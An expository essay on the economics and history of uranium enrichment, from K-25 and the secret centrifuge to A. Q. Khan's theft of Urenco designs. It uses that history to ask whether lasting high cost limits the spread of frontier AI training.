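# Uranium enrichment and frontier AI training: how far cost has limited the spread of a dual-use technology

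## What uranium enrichment is and what its cost consists of

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a nuclear chain reaction, above its natural level of 0.7%. Most power reactors run on enriched uranium, and nuclear weapons can use uranium enriched to a much higher level. Because one plant can make both materials, governments treat enrichment as a dual-use technology, meaning one with civilian and military uses. Krass (1983) recalled in *Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* that, after the Second World War, people usually assumed only the wealthiest industrial countries could afford an enrichment plant.

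Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now compare it with that history. Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its day, takes a lot of compute, the computing power supplied by specialised chips. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) likened those chips to enriched uranium because both are essential physical inputs that few actors have on an industrial scale. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the comparison on the ground that people can copy technical knowledge and finished models without limit. The disagreement raises the broader questions of whether lasting high cost keeps a dangerous technology in few hands, and whether frontier AI training is a dangerous technology whose cost stays high.

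### Isotopes, fuel and weapons material

Isotopes are atoms of the same element that differ in mass. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons. Most of the energy released in a reactor comes from splitting uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant must separate them by their difference in mass, which is 1.27% according to World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*.

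Enrichment is the third stage in making reactor fuel, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026). Miners extract the uranium, a conversion plant turns it into a compound that becomes a gas at fairly low temperatures, an enrichment plant separates the gas, and a factory makes the fuel. All commercial enrichment plants now use gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines in which the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the lighter ones collect nearer the centre. Each machine separates the gas only slightly, so plants connect many of them. The plant produces enriched uranium and a larger quantity of waste, called tails, which still contains some uranium-235.

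The industry classifies enriched uranium by its concentration of uranium-235. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) contains less than 20%. Most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5%, although some advanced reactor designs require nearly 20%. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains 20% or more, and weapons normally use about 90%. A few reactors, such as the Canadian-designed Candu, run on natural uranium and need no enrichment.

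Enriching uranium from 0.7% to 5% takes more work than enriching it from 5% to 90%. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel, or conceivably 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material. By the time the uranium is fit for a power reactor, the plant has already removed about seven-eighths of what it started with. To reach weapons grade, it has to process only the remaining eighth, and less of it at every step. Arms-control officials worry even about a plant that makes only reactor fuel, because producing that fuel is already most of the work towards a weapon.

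Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) estimated in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that the operators of a centrifuge plant could begin turning its LEU into HEU within days.

The main institutional answer is safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards rest on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree to forgo them and accept permanent inspection. In return, these states expect help with peaceful nuclear technology and, eventually, disarmament by the states that have the weapons. As Wood and colleagues explain, safeguards work by deterrence, because inspectors should detect a diversion early enough for other governments to step in. They cannot physically stop a government. A plant that can change its purpose in days leaves little time for detection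 and response, and a secret centrifuge plant, which needs little electricity, may escape notice altogether. Krass found in 1983 that inspectors had very little experience applying safeguards to enrichment plants.

### How the industry measures and prices the work

Enrichers do not sell enriched uranium by weight alone, since a kilogram at 5% takes more effort than a kilogram at 3%. They sell separative work. The standard measure is the separative work unit (SWU), and its definition starts from two statements of what goes in and what comes out. Let F, P and W be the masses of feed, product and waste in kilograms, and f, p and w the fraction of uranium-235 in each. Then

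F = P + W

F × f = P × p + W × w

The first line states that no uranium disappears, and the second that no uranium-235 does. Together they fix how much feed a given product requires:

F = P × (p − w) / (f − w)

The effort is a separate matter. For that, physicists assign each kilogram of uranium a value according to its concentration x. EIA's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), from the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, gives the usual form:

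V(x) = (1 − 2x) × ln((1 − x) / x)

SWU = W × V(w) + P × V(p) − F × V(f)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The function V, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the material approaches purity in either direction. Separative work is the total value of the product and the waste minus the value of the feed. The waste counts because removing uranium-235 from it is also separation. Two plants can do the same number of SWU with very different amounts of electricity, because the SWU, despite its name, is not a unit of energy.

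Reactor fuel typical of this calculation contains 4.5% uranium-235, while natural uranium contains 0.711%. If the waste retains 0.25%, one kilogram of fuel requires (4.5 − 0.25) / (0.711 − 0.25), or about 9.2 kg, of natural uranium.

| Stream | Mass (kg) | Uranium-235 | Value per kg | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 9.22 | 0.711% | 4.87 | 44.9 |
| Product | 1.00 | 4.5% | 2.78 | 2.8 |
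| Waste | 8.22 | 0.25% | 5.96 | 49.0 |

The outgoing streams total 51.8 and the feed 44.9, so the kilogram of fuel takes about 6.9 SWU. Buyers do this sum routinely. Urenco, a large European enricher, has an *SWU Calculator* on its website that calculates the feed and the SWU from the three concentrations.

American utilities paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to EIA. At that price, the separative work for the kilogram in the example costs about $750. The spot price, which applies to one-off purchases, was $200 per SWU on June 30, 2026, according to the American enrichment company Centrus Energy (2026). At the spot price, the same work would cost about $1,370. Utilities presumably paid less because they had signed contracts when enrichment was cheaper.

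The uranium is a separate purchase. The 9.2 kg of feed corresponds to about 24 pounds of uranium oxide, the form in which uranium is priced, and would cost about $1,400 at the 2025 average of $58.46 a pound. The World Nuclear Association puts enrichment at almost half the cost of nuclear fuel. At the average prices American utilities paid in 2025, it was closer to a third of the combined cost of uranium and enrichment, excluding conversion and fuel manufacture.

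To some extent, a buyer can trade the cost of enrichment work against the cost of natural uranium. Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 5% takes 7.9 SWU if the waste contains 0.25% uranium-235 and 8.9 SWU if it contains 0.20%, but the second option uses a kilogram less natural uranium. At 2025 average prices, the extra SWU cost $109 and the uranium it saved was worth about $150.

Electricity used to be a large part of the cost of enrichment. Gaseous diffusion, the first large-scale method, consumed about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, against roughly 50 for a modern centrifuge plant. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one SWU costs $250 with diffusion, more than the whole price of an SWU today, and $5 with centrifuges. Most of the remaining cost is building the plant and filling it with machines. The French company Areva planned, then cancelled, a plant in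 Idaho that would have cost $2 billion and supplied 3.3 million SWU a year, or about $600 of investment for each SWU of yearly capacity.

### One reactor and one weapon

The World Nuclear Association estimates that a large power reactor, of about 1,000 megawatts, needs around 140,000 SWU a year at today's enrichment levels. World Nuclear University (2025), an industry training body, assumes slightly less enriched fuel and estimates 120,000 SWU to produce 20 tonnes of fuel at 3.75% from 140 tonnes of natural uranium. At 2025 contract prices, this enrichment costs roughly $13 million to $15 million a year, a small part of the cost of generating the electricity.

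A weapon requires on the order of thousands of SWU once, far less than the hundred thousand or so that a reactor requires every year. Wood and colleagues calculated that a centrifuge plant built to fuel just one such reactor could instead produce HEU for dozens of weapons a year. The world's plants had a combined capacity of 61.5 million SWU a year in 2022, so a plant able to make material for one weapon a year would have roughly a ten-thousandth of that capacity.

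Such a plant would be too small to matter in the fuel trade, but it would not need to compete there. A weapons programme can use inferior machines, waste material and spend many times the market price on each SWU, provided it ends up with enough HEU. The economics of selling reactor fuel are therefore a poor guide to who can make a bomb.

### Three things that "cost" can mean

Arguments about whether cost limits the spread of uranium enrichment often go wrong because "cost" can mean at least three different quantities, and one can rise while another falls.

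Unit cost is the price of one unit of work, such as one SWU. It matters to utilities, and it depends on politics as much as on engineering. The spot price of an SWU rose from $34 in August 2018 to $200 at the end of 2025, and Centrus Energy attributes the rise mainly to the war in Ukraine and renewed interest in nuclear power. Unit cost is hardly a barrier to weapons, because several thousand SWU would cost about a million dollars at market prices, which almost any government could afford. The obstacle is that no commercial enricher would knowingly sell the work for that purpose. The counterpart in AI is the price of a unit of computation, such as an hour's use of one specialised chip.

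A government that cannot buy enrichment has to build a plant and pay the entry cost, which is the least an actor must spend to reach a fixed result, such as producing one weapon's worth of HEU a year. The best-known low estimate comes from the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes his description of a centrifuge plant of that capacity that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million in 2014. This is an estimate of the minimum cost of a plant, not a record of what any actual programme spent on years of trial and error. For AI, the entry cost is the least anyone must spend to obtain a model with a given level of ability, regardless of how far the leading models have since advanced.

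Frontier cost is the cost of matching those leaders. In enrichment, this means building a commercial plant that can win customers from the established suppliers, which costs billions of dollars. Centrus Energy's planned centrifuge plant in Ohio was estimated to cost $3.5 billion before the project largely stopped in 2009. The company is now trying again, and in January 2026 it announced that it would spend more than $560 million on the factory that makes the centrifuges, not counting the plant that will house them. In 2022, four companies held all but 0.1 million of the world's 61.5 million SWU of yearly capacity: Rosatom of Russia, China's CNNC, Orano of France (formerly Areva) and Urenco. Urenco, from which centrifuge technology later leaked to Pakistan, dates from 1970 and is owned in equal thirds by the British government, the Netherlands and two German utilities. In AI, the frontier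 cost is the price of a training run for one of the strongest models.

On these figures, the frontier cost of enrichment is about a hundred times its entry cost, and this gap explains much of the apparent disagreement among experts. The World Nuclear Association describes enrichment as capital intensive, with significant barriers to entry, but it is referring to a company that wants to sell to utilities. Kemp was writing about a state that wants one bomb, so both descriptions can be accurate.

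Some states want their own fuel supply and are willing to pay more than the market price for it. According to Wood and colleagues, even if national enrichment cost three times the market price, the final cost of nuclear power would rise by less than 10%, which they considered a small premium for energy security. A government can therefore build an uncompetitive plant for energy security and also acquire most of what a weapons programme would need.

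### The claim and the dispute about it

People who cite enrichment as a model for AI often believe that its costs stayed high and that it spread mainly through illicit transfer (theft, smuggling or forbidden sale). If so, cost held back most would-be owners, and the remaining danger came from thieves and smugglers.

The centrifuge reached Pakistan from the Netherlands after Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked for Urenco, copied its designs. Khan's network later sold parts and blueprints to Iran and Libya. But theft is evidence of a cost barrier only if the country could not have developed the design itself, and a country may steal a design just to save time.

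Critics have disputed the claim that costs stayed high for decades. Krass warned in 1983 that newer methods had opened enrichment to smaller, poorer and less technically advanced countries. Kemp (2014) challenges the claim most directly, arguing in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help. Kemp counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, as Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reported, and held that technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

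If that is correct, policies that try to keep the technology scarce are less effective than their supporters believe, and a government's reasons for wanting a weapon matter more. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, thought Kemp's case was strong but doubted that it would settle the debate, because American nuclear specialists have disagreed since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of the technology or reduce demand for it.

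## 1942 to 1970: from gaseous diffusion to a secret centrifuge

The belief that only rich industrial countries could enrich uranium grew largely out of K-25, a wartime plant in Tennessee. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began building the plant in June 1943 and completed it in early 1945. K-25 used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas against a porous barrier. Molecules containing uranium-235 pass through slightly more readily because they are lighter than those containing uranium-238. One pass changes the ratio of the two isotopes by at most 0.4%, according to Wood and colleagues, so the gas must pass through many barriers in succession. K-25 had about 3,000 stages, according to the Nuclear Museum, and compressing the gas at each one took a great deal of electricity.

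The plant cost $500 million and employed 12,000 workers, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*. The building was larger than the Pentagon. Planners had designed Oak Ridge for 13,000 people, but by the summer of 1944 it had 50,000, some of whom worked at other plants. K-25's power station became the largest steam-electric plant in the world, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

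The Nuclear Museum gives a slightly higher cost of $512 million, or $6.5 billion in 2010 dollars. *Profile of World Uranium Enrichment Programs—2009* (Laughter, 2009) estimates that capacity at the end of the war was about 100,000 SWU a year, which is less than one large reactor needs today. The investment comes to about $65,000 in 2010 dollars per SWU of yearly capacity, roughly a hundred times the figure for the centrifuge plant that Areva later planned in Idaho.

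Some of that cost came from haste. The government authorised K-25 in late 1942, before anyone had enriched a sample of uranium by gaseous diffusion, and the builders had finished a third of the plant before researchers found a barrier material that worked. The physicist Henry Smyth explained in the official American account of 1945 that time had mattered more than money (Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces the chapter as *General Discussion Of The Separation Of Isotopes*). The separation plants would have cost less if the government could have waited several months or years. K-25's cost is therefore a poor estimate of the minimum that a country with more time would have had to spend.

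Even so, as Krass recalled, diffusion was the only practical way to enrich uranium in the years after the war. The United States added two larger diffusion plants in the 1950s. The Soviet Union also used the method, and Britain began operating a plant in 1953, China in 1964 and France in 1967. These five countries were also the first to test nuclear weapons, so enrichment seemed to be only for great powers. But one of them, China, was poor. In December 1959 an American official predicted that China would not have diffusion technology for many years, but the Chinese had already begun building their plant.

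### How the centrifuge failed and came back

Early in the war, the centrifuge had been the favoured enrichment method. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, had used one to separate the isotopes of chlorine in 1934. In 1941 the American bomb programme gave the centrifuge nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion (Wellerstein 2012, *Zippe's Centrifuges*). Beams's machines separated uranium isotopes, but they broke down after short runs. The Army withdrew its support in January 1944.

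Wood and colleagues blame the failure on bearings that nobody had yet perfected for such high speeds. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, summarises research by Kemp, who argues that engineers had known most of the necessary solutions since about 1900 and that the project simply gave up on a preliminary design. Wellerstein adds that the Manhattan Project explored many enrichment methods but usually entrusted each to one laboratory under one leading scientist, so nobody else was working on the problem if that scientist chose the wrong approach.

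The United States made a defensible choice when it dropped the unreliable centrifuge during the war, but it made a mistake by continuing to judge the technology by its wartime results. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes how the country had led in centrifuge design, abandoned the centrifuge while it was still immature, and then decided that the machine could not compete with its existing diffusion plants.

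The solution came from the Soviet Union, which had put captured German and Austrian scientists to work on enrichment. They included Max Steenbeck, a German physicist, and Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who did much of the mechanical work. Their early progress was unimpressive, and one returned prisoner told the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that a German colleague had doubted that industry would ever use the centrifuge. By the early 1950s, however, the group had a small machine that ran reliably. *Who Invented the Centrifuge?* (Broad, 2004) describes slow advances without any flash of insight. According to Wellerstein, the machine needed no special materials and contained no real secret, only a few clever engineering changes.

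The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. American intelligence soon found him, and the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the country's nuclear programme, brought him to Washington in early 1957 to describe what the Soviet team had done. In 1958 the AEC recruited him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia, where Beams still led centrifuge research. Zippe succeeded, working in a small laboratory. The project was unclassified, and its progress reports included diagrams and photographs of the machine.

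Zippe also wanted to sell the technology, and he worked with the West German company Degussa. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* describes a full exchange of information between Degussa, the University of Virginia, the AEC and the West German atomic ministry. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union opened its first industrial centrifuge plant in the early 1960s and later replaced all its diffusion equipment.

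### The forecasts of 1960 and 1964

Zippe's results alarmed the AEC, which wanted to know how many countries could now make bomb material. It turned to the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, its contractor at Oak Ridge. The AEC sent its requests on February 15 and 19, 1960, and the study is dated February 26. In its covering letter, *Transmittal of Centrifuge Study* (1960), the company stressed that it had been short of time and had "no special qualifications" for translating American requirements into those of other nations.

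Levin, Hatch and Von Halle (1960), in *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons*, sorted countries into three classes by their level of industry and education. They expected highly industrial countries to need about 5 years to start producing HEU, countries with limited industry 6.5 years, and the least industrial countries 8 years, provided an advanced country helped. They concluded that a small secret plant making enough HEU for a few weapons "would not be too difficult to build" (declassified text quoted in National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, 2012).

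Much of their concern was about electricity. They estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about 4 megawatts, against hundreds or perhaps thousands for a diffusion plant. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the largest diffusion plants did far more enrichment than a small weapons plant would. Diffusion uses fifty times as much electricity as modern centrifuges for the same enrichment, so a diffusion plant matching the output of a 4-megawatt centrifuge plant would need about 200 megawatts. That is still the output of a sizeable power station and hard to hide. In 1961 A. E. Cameron, a chemist at Oak Ridge, judged the chances of finding a deliberately hidden centrifuge plant to be very poor.

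Other American officials had also come to doubt that enrichment required great wealth. In February 1960 the AEC's research director told the CIA, the White House and other agencies that about 20 countries could build a relatively cheap plant producing 500 kg of HEU a year, enough for about ten weapons. Another AEC official estimated that 20 to 30 countries had the necessary skills.

An enrichment plant needs a cascade, a network of connected centrifuges. In February 1960 Levin and colleagues knew of nobody who had successfully run even two together, which they recognised as a large gap in the evidence. Some AEC staff proposed an expanded research programme costing $2 million a year. The commission apparently settled for something closer to a smaller alternative, meant to find out how connected centrifuges would perform and how worried it should be about other countries.

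Union Carbide did the work with a team of no more than 15 people. Within 15 months, according to Kemp, they had learned to make every component themselves and had built and run a cascade that reached 80% efficiency. K-25 had employed 12,000 workers, but it was a production plant, not an experiment. The team also had advantages that few countries could match. It had Zippe's results, and its employer had helped develop the wartime diffusion process. The experiment showed that a few skilled people with a good starting design could solve the cascade problem, but not how long a team would need without that design.

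In 1964 Union Carbide's analysts drew on this experience to revise their forecast, and lengthened their estimates of how long a country would take. They now gave separate estimates for countries with and without technical knowledge of American developments.

| Level of industry | Countries named in 1960 or 1964 | 1960 forecast | 1964, without American knowledge | 1964, with American knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
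| High | West Germany, Sweden, Japan | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Limited | Israel, Brazil, India | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Least | Cuba, Egypt, Peru, Pakistan | 8 years, with help | could not do it | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

The 1960 and 1964 forecasts are closer than they first appear. For countries with American knowledge, the 1964 times are nearly the same as those of 1960, and the 1960 analysts already thought that the least industrial countries would need help. The reasons for the longer times in the 1964 forecast are hard to check, because the Department of Energy withheld much of the text when it released the study.

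The 1964 figures also give a rough official estimate of secrecy's effect. Withholding American knowledge would delay a highly industrial country by three years and a country with limited industry by about two. The least industrial countries could not manage without outside knowledge, so secrecy might determine whether they succeeded at all.

### What the named countries did

The analysts estimated how long a country would need to make a bomb with centrifuges if it tried. Most of the countries they named never tried, so the forecasts cannot be scored as predictions of when each country would make one this way.

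West Germany, Japan and Sweden, the three countries the analysts had rated most capable, did not build nuclear weapons. West Germany pooled its centrifuge work with Britain and the Netherlands and began building its own commercial plant at Gronau in 1982. Japan started a pilot plant in 1979. Sweden also developed the centrifuge, according to *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, but Laughter's 2009 survey lists no Swedish enrichment plant.

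Among the countries with limited industry, Brazil took decades. Its navy designed the centrifuges for a commercial plant at Resende, where the first machines received uranium gas in 2005. India ran a test cascade of 100 centrifuges in 1985 and then built a small plant, reportedly to fuel submarines. India's weapons programme concentrated on plutonium, which is made in reactors and can also power a nuclear bomb. Israel is widely believed to have chosen plutonium as well.

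Cuba, Egypt and Peru had no enrichment plants in 2009, according to Laughter's survey. The analysts had put Pakistan in the same class, but it became the only one of the ten named countries to use centrifuges for a nuclear arsenal, after Khan took designs from the Netherlands.

The analysts were right that the least industrial countries would have to rely on foreign knowledge and imported equipment, as Pakistan did. They were also right that countries such as West Germany and Japan could master the technology. However, they classed countries by ability, which turned out to be a poor predictor of who would build a bomb. At the briefing in February 1960, AEC commissioner John Floberg had pointed out that some governments might want the centrifuge only for reactor fuel, but the forecast of years did not distinguish them from governments that wanted a bomb.

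In the MIT interview, Kemp attributes the restraint of countries such as Sweden partly to their economic and security ties with the United States, which a weapons programme would have endangered. Many governments seem content to know that they could build a bomb if they needed one.

The AEC also slightly misjudged how centrifuges would compete with reactors as a route to a bomb. Its staff considered centrifuges somewhat more attractive because reactors required more specialised equipment, more labour and more uranium, and were harder to hide. But Israel and India both chose reactors, which, unlike centrifuges, were already proven.

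Sorting countries by industry left out their governments' ability to run a research programme, which Kemp says is also necessary. Competent management was harder to buy than machine tools, and Kemp attributes the later failures of Libya and possibly Iraq to their own political and bureaucratic institutions.

### The attempt to keep the centrifuge secret

American efforts to withhold the centrifuge began before most senior officials had heard of it. In 1954 Brazil wanted to buy three low-capacity machines from a company in West Germany, which the Western allies still occupied. Brazil also secretly sent three chemists to learn from Wilhelm Groth, a centrifuge scientist who had worked on enrichment for the Nazi government. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, reconstructed what followed from diplomatic records. Admiral Alvaro Alberto, who led the Brazilian programme, assured the American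 high commissioner in Germany that the machines were for peaceful use. The State Department still opposed the sale, and the allied body responsible for approving such sales rejected it in November.

The ban ended with the occupation, and West Germany delivered the centrifuges a few years later. In 1960 Charles Sullivan of the State Department told Congress that they were slightly obsolete and no particular concern. The machines would have taken many years to produce enough material for a bomb. When a senator asked at the same hearing whether Brazil could copy them, Charles Marshall, the AEC's director of classification, said he thought the Brazilians lacked the knowledge to do so.

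By then American officials worried more about centrifuge research than about the centrifuges. The AEC considered West Germany's centrifuge programme the most complete in the world, and all of it was unclassified. The Dutch were making progress too. If the United States classified only its own work, scientists elsewhere could keep publishing, so it needed its allies to adopt the same rules.

Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, foresaw "terrible problems" with this plan in a letter of March 1960. Secret nuclear research in West Germany would look like a weapons programme, which the country had promised not to have. German companies might suspect that the Americans wanted to protect their monopoly on reactor fuel, and refuse to cooperate. Hartman preferred an international enrichment plant or joint European development. John McCone, the chairman of the AEC, thought that export controls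 and secrecy would work only for a while. He suggested selling American reactor fuel so cheaply that nobody else would find enrichment worthwhile. Low prices might have deterred companies, but they probably would not have deterred a government that wanted a bomb.

American officials nevertheless travelled to Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960, and found the Germans more receptive than they had expected. West Germany's main condition was that Britain and the Netherlands also classify their centrifuge information, because it could not legally classify its own work if the same information was public in either country. Each government's decision therefore depended on the others.

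The talks also showed how much was already public. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, noted that the Germans had published widely on how gas flows in a centrifuge and even on cascades. They had not published their practical know-how, and Kistemaker thought this might be the key to controlling the technology. Historians and engineers now call such know-how tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by doing the work and cannot fully pass on in documents. The British were less optimistic, believing that another country might be able to use the open literature to connect centrifuges and produce HEU, even if too inefficiently to compete commercially.

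The effort to keep the centrifuge secret ended up publicizing it around the world. Someone gave details of the confidential talks on classification to *Nucleonics Week*, a trade publication, and a furious West German diplomat said that his government might be better off without that kind of classification. In October 1960 the story reached the front pages of *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Time's *Atoms at Retail* warned that Mao, Castro or Nasser might soon have a bomb.

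West Germany announced that it would classify its new centrifuge research, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. With Britain and the United States, which had already classified theirs, they formed what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement". It was unwritten, and the Germans later resisted American attempts to make it formal. Sullivan told Congress that it aimed only to classify further developments, since nobody could take back what scientists had already published.

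Few of the people involved expected the secrecy to last indefinitely. Groth told the AEC in September 1960 that state secrecy had come rather late and might discourage investment, though it could help marginally to slow the spread of weapons. McCone thought that an advanced country such as Switzerland could develop the centrifuge whenever it chose, and that control might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

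The United States applied the policy strictly at home. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held a clearance for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. An AEC task force reviewed the policy around January 1967 and supported keeping it, but conceded that a determined country might make significant progress from unclassified information alone.

It is difficult to say how much delay the agreement caused. Sweden and several other countries developed centrifuges without joining it, and many countries that did not build enrichment plants had no strong reason to want one. The policy probably mattered most for countries like Pakistan, which the analysts judged could not have succeeded without outside knowledge, and those countries also had the most to gain from stealing it.

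Meanwhile, the three European governments were commercializing the centrifuge. West Germany set up a state company in 1964 to develop an economical machine, and on March 4, 1970, it signed the Treaty of Almelo with Britain and the Netherlands to develop and exploit the technology together through Urenco. More engineers and suppliers would now need access to designs that the governments had spent a decade trying to protect.

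## 1972 to 2004: A. Q. Khan's theft, Pakistan's plant and the sales network

Urenco, the joint British, Dutch and West German company, came to run enrichment plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England. The Treaty of Almelo set out what Urenco describes as robust safeguards against misuse of its technology. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026), the company's plants still use centrifuges based largely on its own development work, and the British government now wants its help with military enrichment too.

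Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, bought some of its research from outside firms, including FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam. In May 1972 FDO hired Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had left Pakistan for Europe in 1961 and had just finished a doctorate in Belgium. The Dutch authorities vetted him lightly. TIME's *How another country is joining the nuclear club* reports that he filled in a questionnaire and wrote that he expected to become a Dutch citizen soon. Within a week he visited the plant at Almelo, according to Laufer's *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (2005). He had no clearance to enter it, but his employers consented, and he went back many times.

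Pakistan had lost a war with India in December 1971, and with it the territory that became Bangladesh. Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, told his scientists to build a nuclear bomb. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and that September Khan wrote to Bhutto offering to help. Corera (2006), in *Shopping for Bombs*, portrays Khan as an opportunist who realised what his job gave him access to. In Corera's account, the Pakistani government told Khan to go back to the Netherlands and collect what he could.

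Late in 1974 UCN asked Khan to translate the designs of two advanced German centrifuges into Dutch, and for 16 days he had unsupervised access to them. On December 15, 1975, he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 suppliers of centrifuge parts and materials. Khan and his supporters rejected the word "stolen" and said he had simply learned a lot. The list of suppliers may have been as valuable as the blueprints, because Pakistan could not make most of the parts itself.

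Experts disagree about which designs Khan's first centrifuge, the P-1, was based on. Laufer traces it to one of the German machines. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group that campaigns against the arms trade, cites experts who found that some parts resembled a newer Dutch model, the 4-M, which UCN was still developing when Khan worked there. A secret Dutch government report noted in 1979 that Khan had seen 4-M technology, but the government left this out of the version it gave parliament in 1980. Until the radio programme Argos (2005) disclosed the omission, the public had assumed that Khan took outdated designs.

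### The warnings and the Dutch court case

Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he joined FDO, because he asked for technical information unrelated to his work. In October 1975 FDO moved him away from enrichment. Justice minister Piet Hein Donner told the lower house of the Dutch parliament in January 2006 that a security official at the economics ministry had prompted the transfer. A limited inquiry then found no reason to do more.

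Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO whom Khan had asked to photograph centrifuge drawings, tried hardest to raise the alarm. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), Veerman twice telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously in 1975 to report his suspicions of a foreign colleague. In September 1976 he repeated them in detail to its directors, with an intelligence officer present. In 1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret material. FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman that October and let him go in July 1978, citing a shortage of work. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority recognised him as a whistleblower in 2020 and concluded that his dismissal was probably connected with his reports.

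Urenco's other owners apparently learned of the affair late. Hansard (1980) records the MP Tam Dalyell asking the British prime minister why the Dutch had waited four years to tell Britain about the security breaches at Almelo. She replied that a confidential Dutch report covered how much Dutch officials had understood of what Khan was doing, and that she could not discuss its findings.

Donner said that prosecutors had no hard evidence before 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. On November 14, 1983, a court in Amsterdam convicted Khan in his absence of trying to obtain secret information and sentenced him to four years in prison. An appeal court overturned the verdict in 1985 because the summons had gone to an address where Khan did not live. The following June, prosecutors decided not to try him again, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, an archive of Dutch nuclear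 history. Donner defended their decision on the grounds that Pakistan would not have extradited Khan and a second summons might also have failed to reach him, though he said the appeal had not changed the substance of the verdict. Critics in parliament replied that Khan had visited the Netherlands several times afterwards, sometimes with official permission.

In 2005 Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said that the Netherlands had let Khan go because American intelligence asked it to. Khan's case file also turned out to be missing. Dawn quoted Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced him, as saying "we just don't lose things like that". Archive inspectors thought that officials had probably destroyed the file under the normal rules, but could not rule out that somebody had borrowed it and never returned it. Donner had found no sign of American influence, but Laufer also reports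 that American officials twice persuaded the Dutch not to arrest Khan so that they could keep watching him. If they did, the surveillance was a poor substitute for an arrest, because Western intelligence services later missed when he began to sell.

In the 2006 debate the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, offered another excuse, wrongly claiming that nobody had seen the centrifuge as a proliferation threat until the early 1970s. According to Burr (2019), in *Maintain Impediments*, fear of proliferation had prompted the allies' secrecy agreement of the early 1960s, which Khan's activities undermined. Corera's explanation, that officials did not believe a developing country could master enrichment, is more convincing. This old assumption had made the Dutch careless, which helped Pakistan acquire the technology.

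### From the blueprints to Kahuta

Pakistan began buying centrifuge components from Urenco's European suppliers in August 1975, four months before Khan came home. He first joined the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which already ran a bomb programme, and quarrelled with its staff. In July 1976 Bhutto gave him his own laboratory and complete control of enrichment. Pakistan built the plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

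This arrangement gave Pakistan a capable organisation, which Kemp thought Libya and possibly Iraq lacked. Khan had political protection, a single task and apparently no budget to worry about. Shi-chin Lin of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies quotes an aide to Pervez Musharraf, a later president, as saying that Khan "could buy anything at any price".

Kahuta first enriched uranium on April 4, 1978, less than 28 months after Khan left the Netherlands. Laufer dates the first bomb's worth of HEU to the mid-1980s, so the effort took about ten years. In 1964, Union Carbide's analysts had forecast close to that, nine years, for a country in Pakistan's class with outside help, although Pakistan relied on European rather than American knowledge.

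It is harder to say how much time the theft saved. A Dutch government inquiry concluded in 1980 that Pakistan had gained "considerable" time in setting up a pilot plant, although the investigators could not prove that Khan had deliberately passed on secrets. The 1964 analysts' view implies that Pakistan would have had no programme without the theft, while Kemp's implies that the theft saved only some years.

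Pakistan had the blueprints but lacked the industry to make what they described. Albright and Hinderstein argue in *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (2006) that Pakistan could not have developed centrifuges without extensive foreign help, and that thirty years later it still depended on imported spare parts, special materials and instruments.

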